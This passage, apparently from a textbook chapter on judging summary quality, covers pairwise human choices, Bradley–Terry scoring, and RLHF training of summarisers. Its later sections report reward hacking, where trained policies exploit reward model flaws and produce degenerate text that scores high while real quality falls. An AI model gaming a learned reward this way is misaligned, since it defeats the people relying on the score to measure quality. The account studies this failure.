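*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) uses no human references. Nine language models summarise an article, and another model splits the summaries into units. A program then groups units with similar meanings, and each unit's weight is the number of units in its group. A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the square root of its length, which limits the advantage of longer summaries. Wang and colleagues used the resulting rankings to train a smaller model.

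They compared this with asking a language model to rank the nine summaries directly. When the summaries stayed in the same order, repeated runs of direct ranking had an agreement of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When the researchers shuffled the summaries, agreement fell to 0.03. SCURank doesn't depend on the order, and its agreement was 0.85. Human judges also preferred the summaries of the model trained with SCURank. On one of the two news datasets, the judges chose that model's summaries 40% of the time and those of the model trained with direct rankings 20% of the time. The rest were ties.

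SCURank is efficient enough to use in training, but its weights reflect what language models tend to include, and their summaries are less varied than people's. If most of the nine models make the same mistake, the false unit gets a high weight because the scoring step does not use the source.

### What the weights leave out

Even with human references, the Pyramid method doesn't specifically penalise false statements. F's question about paying extra rent gets a weight of zero, the same as a harmless remark about the weather. In 2003, Passonneau and Nenkova considered giving incorrect information a negative weight, but wrote that the automatic methods of the time rarely produced any.

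Broad units can also hide missing details. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared professional disaster reports with reports that language models wrote from social media posts. He measured completeness with a checklist of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and funding, drawn from the professional reports. For Cyclone Idai, one model judge gave the best group of machine reports 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, although three other judges scored the professional reports higher. Across three disasters, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of those figures weren't in the posts, so the models could hardly have included them, but the checklist still made the reports look nearly complete.

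The Pyramid method doesn't measure how well a summary reads, either. Its score stays the same if someone shuffles the sentences, or if a fact appears without the context a reader needs to understand it. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledge this. They intended the method to measure only the choice of content, alongside a separate evaluation of the writing.

The weights also assume that a fact is important if many people include it. That is reasonable for the murder in the Fortuyn summaries, but less so for facts that some good writers leave out. One of the original Philippine Airlines summaries doesn't mention the failed talks with Cathay Pacific. Its score fell from 0.76 with the other three original summaries as references to 0.52 with nine references, partly because many of the new writers had included the talks. The lower score may reflect the omission of an important fact, or only a different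 view of the story.

Weights from a few references can also be accidental. When Passonneau and Nenkova asked people to write new summaries after reading the four existing ones, a fact that only one of the four had mentioned occasionally appeared in every new summary. The new writers evidently thought it mattered once they had seen it. More references reduce this kind of accident, but they also add new content. The number of units for each group of articles grew from 34–40 with four summaries to about 60 with ten, so the next valid summary may well contain something that isn't in the pyramid yet.

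Finally, the weights depend on what the writers thought the summary was for. The landlord's offer matters to a housing adviser, but it has the lowest weight in the pyramid made from V1 and V3. Several housing advisers could write new references that gave it more weight. They would have to write references for every other post too, and people who read the forum for another reason would need their own set of references.

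## How a choice between two summaries measures quality

A developer who wants to know whether V1 or V2 is the better summary of the tenant's post can do without references and simply ask people. Labelers, who are paid to judge summaries, read the post and pick the better of the two. The argument that their choices measure quality goes like this:

1. People can recognise the better of two summaries even if they can't state a formula for quality.
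2. They can judge from the source, so nobody has to write a reference.
3. In making one choice, they weigh content, accuracy and length together.
4. So the share of people who choose one summary over another measures its quality, and a valid summary loses nothing for differing from some other valid summary.

In the tenant's case, labelers should nearly always choose V1 or V2 over the false summary F and split fairly evenly between V1 and V2. This is the pattern required for training, and ROUGE couldn't produce it. The argument depends on labelers reading carefully and choosing for good reasons.

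### Testing the premises

The best support for the first premise comes from tasks with a known right answer. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks, with 100 workers per task. Each worker was randomly assigned either to estimate a number for every item or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors. Workers who compared the sizes of two circles were wrong 6% of the time, against 18% for those who estimated each size separately. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. So people don't seem to compare two things by first giving each a score.

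The workers did much worse at deciding which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes. They were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding spelling mistakes takes slow reading, and so does checking a summary against its source. F differs from V1 by only a few words, and a labeler who skims past them has no reason to prefer V1.

Comparing summaries without a reference can be an advantage, because the reference may be poor. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 news articles whose published highlights labelers had rated at least three points lower, on a seven-point scale, than the article's first three sentences. Thirteen of the 20 sets of highlights left out a key point, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. A reference-based metric would have scored other summaries by their similarity to these highlights.

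Without a reference, though, labelers may fall back on their own taste. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had workers score summaries that 12 programs wrote of 100 news articles, either with the article or with only the summaries. The programs' average scores under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.93, and both sets of scores rose with the length of the summaries. Programs that write attractive summaries may also cover the articles better, which could explain some of this. But that doesn't easily explain the results for four workers examined individually. A worker's scores with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other people's scores for the same summaries and article. The workers gave scores from 1 to 5 rather than choosing between summaries, but a labeler making a choice could rely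 on the same personal taste.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object to the third premise. They argue that a single overall judgement mixes up how well a summary reads with how much it tells the reader, so a fluent but thin summary can win. For each source, their crowd workers judged one human summary and five by leading language models. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while two of the models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

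However, when the same workers ranked the six summaries by overall quality, they put the human summary above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. Fluency evidently didn't outweigh content in these rankings. Rating each quality separately may have made the workers more careful, but we can't tell, because the study had no group that gave only an overall ranking. A choice between two summaries also doesn't record the labeler's reasons, even when the labeler has weighed everything sensibly.

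### How the 2020 labelers chose

Stiennon and colleagues went to some trouble to make sure that labelers chose for the right reasons. They first made many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions. New labelers then went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Each comparison then had three steps:

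1. The labeler read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean.
2. The labeler read the post and compared the two summaries.
3. The labeler marked a nine-point scale, running from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was.

The first step matters because someone who has read the post fills in gaps without noticing. V2 ends with "Can I stop paying?" A labeler who knows the post will take this to mean the rent, but someone who has read only V2 might think of the heating bill. Writing down an interpretation before reading the post exposes such ambiguity. It also puts the labeler in the position of the intended reader, who sees only the summary.

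The instructions listed six qualities, with the more important ones generally nearer the top:

- essence: whether the summary represents the post well
- clarity: whether it is easy to follow
- accuracy: whether its information matches the post
- purpose: whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice
- concision: whether it is short and to the point
- style: whether it sounds like the post

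They then told labelers that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and that the labelers would learn to make these trade-offs from practice and feedback.

The researchers used choices almost entirely because they could name the qualities of a good summary but didn't know how much each should count. If they had known, say, that accuracy counts twice as much as concision, they could have had people score each quality and added up the weighted scores. Instead, they had people weigh the qualities themselves by choosing between two summaries.

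One example shows how hard it can be to weigh coverage against accuracy. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both the dresses and the bridal party, but it states that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. The other is entirely accurate but misses most of the post, mentioning only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second. Their instructions put essence above accuracy but could not specify how much inaccuracy to accept for a fuller account.

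Still, the instructions do define quality in part. A summary doesn't have to match the style of its source, and a housing adviser might well prefer a neutral summary to one that sounds like the tenant. When the same labelers rated summaries of news articles, the researchers told them to worry less about flowing sentences and about matching the article's intent. The researchers narrowed the definition further during training by dropping people whose judgements differed too much from their own. The labelers' choices therefore measure quality roughly as the researchers understood it. That is reasonable if the researchers have a clear purpose in mind, but anyone who measures quality this way still has to decide what they want from a summary.

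### From choices to scores

Training a model takes a number for each summary, and a pile of choices doesn't provide one directly. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate a positive strength, *p*, and assumes that the strengths set the odds of each choice:

**Chance of choosing A over B = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))**

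If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, people choose A three times out of four. It is easier to work with the natural logarithm of the strength, which we can call the score, *s*. Replacing each *p* with e^s and dividing the top and bottom by e^s(A) gives:

**Chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))**

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, and approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. To go the other way, from choices to scores, we take the logarithm of the odds:

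**s(A) − s(B) = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)**

| Share choosing A | Odds | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Score differences add up, so the model also predicts choices between summaries that nobody has compared. Suppose 75% of people choose A over B, and 75% choose B over C. Each difference in score is ln 3, or about 1.10, so A scores about 2.20 higher than C. That difference gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90% of people will choose A over C.

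Suppose that for the tenant's post, 95% of labelers choose V1 over F, 95% choose V2 over F, and labelers split evenly between V1 and V2. If F's score is 0, V1 and V2 both get 2.94.

Stiennon and colleagues used this formula to train their reward model, a program that predicts which summary people will choose. They trained it only on which summary the labeler chose, not on the labeler's position on the nine-point scale, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a confident one. Most pairs also had only one labeler. One choice can't show whether 55% or 95% of people would agree, so the model had to estimate the size of the gap between the two summaries from choices between other summaries.

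### What the scores leave open

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the average score of the human-written references to 0. A positive score then means that a summary is better than the average reference, though the average reference may not be good.

The choices also don't show how a summary of one source compares with a summary of another, because labelers never choose between a summary of the tenant's post and a summary of the wedding post. If we added 5 to the score of every summary of the tenant's post and left the wedding scores unchanged, the model would predict every choice equally well. As Shah and colleagues point out, comparisons determine the scores only if they link all the items together. A reward model gives both posts' summaries a score, but no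 labeler's choice directly tests whether a summary that scores 3 for one post is better than a summary that scores 2 for the other.

A score difference also measures how consistently people prefer one summary, which isn't the same as how much better it is. If 95% of labelers prefer V1 to a copy with "boiler" misspelled, V1 scores 2.94 higher than the copy. That is the same as its lead over F, even though the copy only has a typo and F would mislead the reader about what the tenant is asking.

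Finally, the model assumes that all the candidates for a source fit on one scale, so people's choices shouldn't go round in a circle. They can do so even when every labeler is consistent. Take V1, V2 and V3 ("My heating failed three weeks ago. Am I allowed to hold back rent?"), and three equally common kinds of reader:

- A housing adviser wants the facts of the dispute and ranks them V1, V2, V3.
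- Someone skimming for quarrels with landlords wants brevity and ranks them V2, V3, V1.
- A lawyer wants a precise question and ranks them V3, V1, V2.

Two thirds of these readers choose V1 over V2, and two thirds choose V2 over V3. From those two results, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 80% will choose V1 over V3, but only a third do. The model's best fit to all three results gives the summaries equal scores, which hides each group's clear favourite.

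Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, an overview of a book chapter on training with human feedback, notes that real preferences routinely break the assumption that choices don't form circles. They also change over time and with context. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a language model acting as a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, and found them in 10.8% of samples for a smaller model and 7.6% for a larger one. People's rates could be quite different.

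### Ratings as an alternative

Many researchers use ratings instead of choices. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which 56% of studies of computer-generated text used rating scales.

People use rating scales differently. One labeler's 5 is another's 6, and the same labeler may become stricter during a long session. A judge can also reach the end of the scale. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a judge who gives a bad text the lowest rating and then has to rate a worse one. Choosing between two summaries avoids both problems. The survey also describes an experiment by Belz and Kow (2010), in which choices detected differences between systems better than ratings did and varied less from judge to judge.

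In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts on Chinese painting rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the experts' rankings scored 0.80 when they came from comparisons and 0.70 when they came from ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

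The choices ranked the paintings but didn't show how good any of them was, so the ratings were still useful. The researchers took the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and used the choices to place the others around them. A similar method could give summaries an absolute scale, although judging a summary, unlike judging a painting, involves checking it against a source.

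The advantage of choices over ratings is less clear for text. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. But in the task closest to judging summaries, evaluating advertising taglines, people disagreed with one another almost as often when they compared taglines (29% of the time) as when they scored them (31%). A choice also has only two possible outcomes, so it carries less information than a rating on a long scale. The researchers conclude that comparisons are better only when people make few enough errors in them.

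Steen and Markert (*How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, 2021) tested both methods on summaries of 100 news articles. People either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked five summaries of the same article, with no ties allowed. The table shows how much people agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Quality judged | Ranking | Rating |
|---|---|---|
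| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Repetition | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Ranking worked better for coherence, where the summaries differed. Most summaries had no repetition, so most repetition ratings were 7, and people who had to rank them anyway probably did so more or less arbitrarily. Labelers can also choose arbitrarily between V1 and V2. Over many labelers, these choices average out to about 50%, but if only one labeler sees the pair, the result looks like a real preference.

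### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and choices for 500 pairs of answers to users' requests. They report that the ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of the pairs, and their figures show that most of these disagreements involved a tie.

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same answer | 27% |
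| Both methods gave a tie | 13% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14% |

When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. Ratings gave a tie for 41% of the pairs, and choices gave a tie for 31%.

Some of the contradictions seem to arise because people notice different things when they see two answers together than when they rate each one separately. In one case, the people comparing two answers found one dull and chose the other for its density. The people rating them separately marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions.

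Bansal and colleagues also found that an evaluation method can favour models trained with the same method. They picked the best of 64 answers from the same model, using a reward model trained on either choices or ratings. When people judged the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were similar, at 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who both trains and tests with choices may therefore overestimate the improvement.

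A more serious worry is that comparing texts side by side draws attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. They instructed that model to keep the answer's factual claims, even wrong ones. When the judges compared the answers again, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preferred answer changed in only about 9%.

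Scores might change less often simply because they miss differences in quality. In a second test, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Identical scores were correct here, but a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also have produced them. The researchers therefore also tested pairs in which one answer broke some of the instructions. Both methods usually identified the better answer until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. Comparisons then became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while scores remained about as accurate as before. So the scores did detect differences in quality, at least for mistakes that a program can check.

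This is good evidence about language models that judge chatbot answers, but weaker evidence about people who choose between summaries, because no people took part and the texts were of a different kind. The 35% figure also comes from answers with no agreed winner. If two answers were already nearly equal, a rewrite could reasonably change the result.

Stiennon and colleagues used both methods. They trained on choices, but had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality to find out what had improved. They also used ratings for news articles, where their models' summaries were about half as long as those from the models they wanted to compare against. Under the guide for accuracy ratings, a summary with a substantial statement that contradicts the post should get about 4, and even a trivial unsupported detail keeps it from scoring above 5. F therefore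 gets a low accuracy rating regardless of which other summaries are available. In a comparison, F loses to V1 but would win against an even more misleading summary.

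## What happened when models were trained on choices instead of ROUGE

Researchers had trained summarising programs on ROUGE scores for several years before OpenAI's labelers made their comparisons. The usual alternative was supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a source's reference summary one word at a time. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) pointed out that supervised learning doesn't allow for the many valid ways to phrase and order a summary, while ROUGE partly does. They therefore tried reinforcement learning, which scores complete summaries and makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

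The researchers' model wrote two summaries of each news article. It wrote one by taking the most probable word at every step and the other by drawing words at random in proportion to their probability. Training made the random summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower one. They also trained a version that combined this objective with supervised learning. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

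| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reference | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Raise ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points, but it cut readability by more than a third and also lowered relevance. In one example, about the racing driver Jenson Button, the summary starts with a normal sentence and ends in fragments such as "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps". It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against 42 for the supervised model's summary. The fragments presumably added a few matching words, and ROUGE doesn't penalize bad grammar.

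The model trained with both supervised learning and ROUGE had the best ratings. Supervised learning kept its writing close to ordinary sentences, which left it less room to raise its ROUGE score by matching words in strange ways. This didn't make ROUGE a better measure of summary quality.

### Changing only the reward

Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on the same 2,500 rated summaries that had shown how badly ROUGE identifies good ones. Nobody had compared the summaries directly, so the researchers used the ratings to make comparisons. They formed all ten pairs from each article's five summaries and trained the model to give the higher-rated summary in each pair the higher score. The model used the article and the candidate summary but no reference. On articles outside its training data, its scores correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings, compared with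 0.26 to 0.30 for ROUGE.

Böhm and colleagues then used their reward model to retrain an existing program that extracts sentences from an article and rephrases them. They retrained only the extraction step, which the program's developers had trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3, while ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The new version had the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the old one on 15%.

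Twenty articles is a small test, although the difference was statistically significant. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers made the new version stop at about the old one's usual length. The new version also repeated itself less, with redundant sentences in two of its summaries compared with six of the old version's.

### Labelers who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used direct choices on a much larger scale. Labelers picked the best of four candidate summaries for a Reddit post or a news article, and the researchers trained one model for each kind of text on up to 60,000 of these choices. When three labelers judged each source, the majority preferred the model's summary to the reference for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

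But the models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers called them "smart copiers" because they rarely copied useless openings such as "hi" or "hello". The models may not have learned this from the labelers' choices, since the original language model also skipped such openings. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

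Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from the source is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that the source fully supported 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries. For supervised models, the figures were 8 and 19, partly because those models swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. The researchers told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, so copying was a reasonable way to satisfy the instructions.

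That doesn't explain why labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to the reference 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly looked for copied text, which is quick to check. They concluded that the labelers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. They had also collected choices continuously while the model trained, so by the time they identified a careless labeler, the model might already have trained on that person's choices.

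The models learned to produce what labelers rewarded, but the labelers' reasons for rewarding it were a problem. Ziegler and colleagues also warned against testing a model with the same labelers who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to suit them.

### The 2020 training method

Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Ziegler's, changed the labelling first. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, and trained and monitored the labelers closely. They used 123,169 Reddit posts whose references were between 24 and 48 tokens long, and went through four steps:

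1. They trained a language model by supervised learning to predict the references. This became the starting model.
2. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, which came from the starting model, other models and the references.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy, the model that writes the summaries, to raise the reward model's score.

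The researchers then had labelers compare some of the new policy's summaries, and trained the next reward model on all the comparisons so far. By the end they had 64,832 comparisons. More than 8,000 of these were between summaries by policies trained against an earlier reward model.

The reward model was a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that turned its output into a single number, *r*. For each comparison, it scored both summaries, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference into a predicted chance that the labeler would choose each one. Training then reduced the following loss, averaged over the comparisons:

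**Loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))**

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. Suppose a labeler chooses V1, the accurate summary of the tenant's post, over the false summary F. If the reward model scores them equally, it gives V1 a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. If V1 leads by 2.94, that chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If F leads by 2.94, the loss is 3.00. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, and training on them raises V1's score and lowers F's.

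The researchers tested the larger reward model on pairs in which one summary was known to be better. When someone had edited a summary to improve it, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other people chose it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, an error similar to the one in F, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

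The reward model also made some odd mistakes. In about 42% of cases, it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone. The smaller reward model usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

Since a policy could exploit such mistakes, the reward included a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

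**Reward = r(summary) − β × ln(P_new ÷ P_start)**

P_new is the probability that the policy writes this exact summary, P_start is the probability that the starting model does, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the main experiments, β was 0.05. If the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.35. By the end of training, the logarithm averaged 14 for the larger policy, so the average penalty was 0.7. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a summary that scores 0.7 higher than another is the one two people in three prefer. The policy could still write very differently from the starting model, but only where the score rose by enough to offset the penalty.

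The penalty also encouraged the policy to keep some variety in its writing. More importantly, it kept the summaries similar to those labelers had compared, so there was some evidence for the reward model's scores.

### Results on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred each model's summary to the post's reference summary. The policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times larger won 43%. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

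The policies wrote longer summaries than the references, which could account for some of their success. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each choice from who wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. The larger policy's estimated win rate fell to about 65% when the summaries were equally long. At that model size, length explained about a third of the gap between the policy and the supervised model. The formula is very simple, but the policy also did better than the supervised model at every length the researchers examined.

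The policies didn't simply copy the posts either. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size.

Labelers also rated summaries individually, and gave the larger policy's summaries the top overall rating, 7 out of 7, 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the references. The biggest improvement was in coverage. The references' low share of top ratings suggests that they were not very hard to beat, and the supervised models had learned to imitate them.

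### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then had the policies summarise news articles without further training. The table shows the average overall ratings for the 6.7-billion-parameter models and several alternatives.

| Summaries | Average length in characters | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |
| Policy, Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
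| Supervised model, news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| Published highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were only a little over half as long. It would probably have done much worse if it had only learned tricks that suit Reddit posts. The reward model also remained useful on news, where its scores matched labelers' choices between summaries 66.5% of the time.

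On news, however, the policy's summaries were rated below the article's first three sentences, which got the highest rating, partly because they were the longest. This makes news a poor test of summarising skill, which is one reason the researchers trained on Reddit posts, where copying a few sentences worked badly.

### Testing the two targets directly

So far, the comparison with ROUGE is indirect, because the supervised models were trained to predict reference summaries rather than to raise ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues also ran two tests that were more direct.

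One test checked how often each measure picked the same summary from a pair as a labeler did. Both summaries came from the same model, so a measure couldn't match the labeler's choice just by telling a better model from a worse one.

| Measure | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Length | 57% | 56% |
| Larger reward model | 70% | 62% |

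ROUGE predicted which of the supervised model's summaries people would choose no better than a rule based on length, and its accuracy fell to chance on the policy's better summaries. Part of this drop is probably because the policy's summaries were harder to judge, since the reward model's accuracy also fell by about 8 points and labelers agreed with one another on them only about 60% of the time. But the reward model still predicted people's choices better than chance.

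The other test used best-of-N selection. A single supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the measure under test selects the one with the highest score. Labelers then compare that summary with the reference. The model stays the same, so the measure alone decides the result. A larger N tests the measure harder, because unusual summaries have more chances to score highest.

The researchers tried values of N up to 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but the improvement peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models they tested, even though ROUGE used the post's reference summary and the reward models did not. Using the reference may even have hurt the results, because strong selection by ROUGE favours summaries that share the reference's faults, while a reward model can give its highest score to a summary better than the reference.

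### Pushing the reward model too far

A reward model only predicts what people would choose. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths. Labelers liked the summaries more after mild training, but with stronger training the predicted preference kept rising while the real one fell. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's choices.

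The most extreme policy turned a post about a broken fridge into "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and a plea for help. It used nearly the same phrases for posts about gymnastics and a roommate's rent. A reader can still identify the subject of each post, but no labeler would choose these summaries over an ordinary one. The average logarithm in the penalty formula reached about 250 for this policy, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies.

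This is over-optimisation, which means raising a score so far that the quality it stood for falls. Measuring it in detail required far more human judgements than Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could afford, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised against them while tracking the gold score.

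The gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas described the curve. Let *d* be the square root of the average logarithm in the penalty formula, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Then:

**Best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)**

**Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)**

α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β how fast the gains wear off (this β is unrelated to the penalty's). In an invented best-of-N example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.8 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and falls back to 0, the starting model's level, at a distance of 5. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula on values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

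Random error in the reward model explains part of this. Among thousands of summaries, the one with the highest score is likely to be good, but also likely to be one that the model overrates. If true quality and error vary equally and independently, following a bell curve, then only half of any gain in the score is real. True quality would still rise in that case, but more slowly, and Gao and colleagues note that an actual fall needs another cause. Judging by the fridge summary, one cause may be that the policy produced kinds of text that labelers had never compared, where the scores had little to do with quality.

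Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. Their gold judge was also a model, so the experiment measures how far a learned score can diverge from the judge it imitates, but not whether that judge agreed with people.

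Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. They prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

**√(the smaller of ln M and K)**

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting model, measured as the average logarithm itself. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation brings no real gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises this limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. In experiments over that range, again with a model as the judge, the formula closely fitted the best gains. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some settings, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns.

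Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. It makes the chosen summary more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. In effect, a summary's score in the same logistic loss is how much the policy has raised its probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates under such methods, as judged by GPT-4, follow the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

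Another remedy is to keep collecting human feedback on the policy's latest outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did between rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. Optimising for ROUGE also stops improving summaries after a point, and in the best-of-N test it reached that point sooner than optimising for the reward model did.

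### Was it the choices or the reinforcement learning?

The result of 61% against 43% compares two models that differ in several ways. The policy was trained with both human comparisons and reinforcement learning, and the supervised model with neither. Reinforcement learning might improve a summariser whatever the reward, perhaps because the model trains on its own complete summaries instead of predicting the next word of someone else's.

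The earlier experiments suggest that the improvement came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Paulus and colleagues used reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, readability fell sharply. Böhm and colleagues kept the same algorithm, changed only the reward, and got better ratings. Even in best-of-N selection, which involves no reinforcement learning, selecting with a reward model gave better summaries than selecting with ROUGE from the same model's outputs.

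*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) used DPO, which also does without reinforcement learning, to train a 6-billion-parameter model on summaries that Stiennon's labelers had judged. It also tested a variant that accounts for how much better the preferred summary was. With both methods, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the human references on average when the models wrote with little randomness. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human judges, but the result is further evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't explain most of the gain.

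The best-of-N test is therefore a good answer to the sceptic's objection, but a fairly narrow one. It shows that a reward model trained on tens of thousands of choices is a better target than ROUGE with one reference. It doesn't show that choices are better than ratings, which also worked for Böhm and colleagues. Using the same group of labelers to train and test a model also remains a concern, though Stiennon's labelers, unlike Ziegler's, mostly chose as the researchers would have.

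### The missing demonstrations

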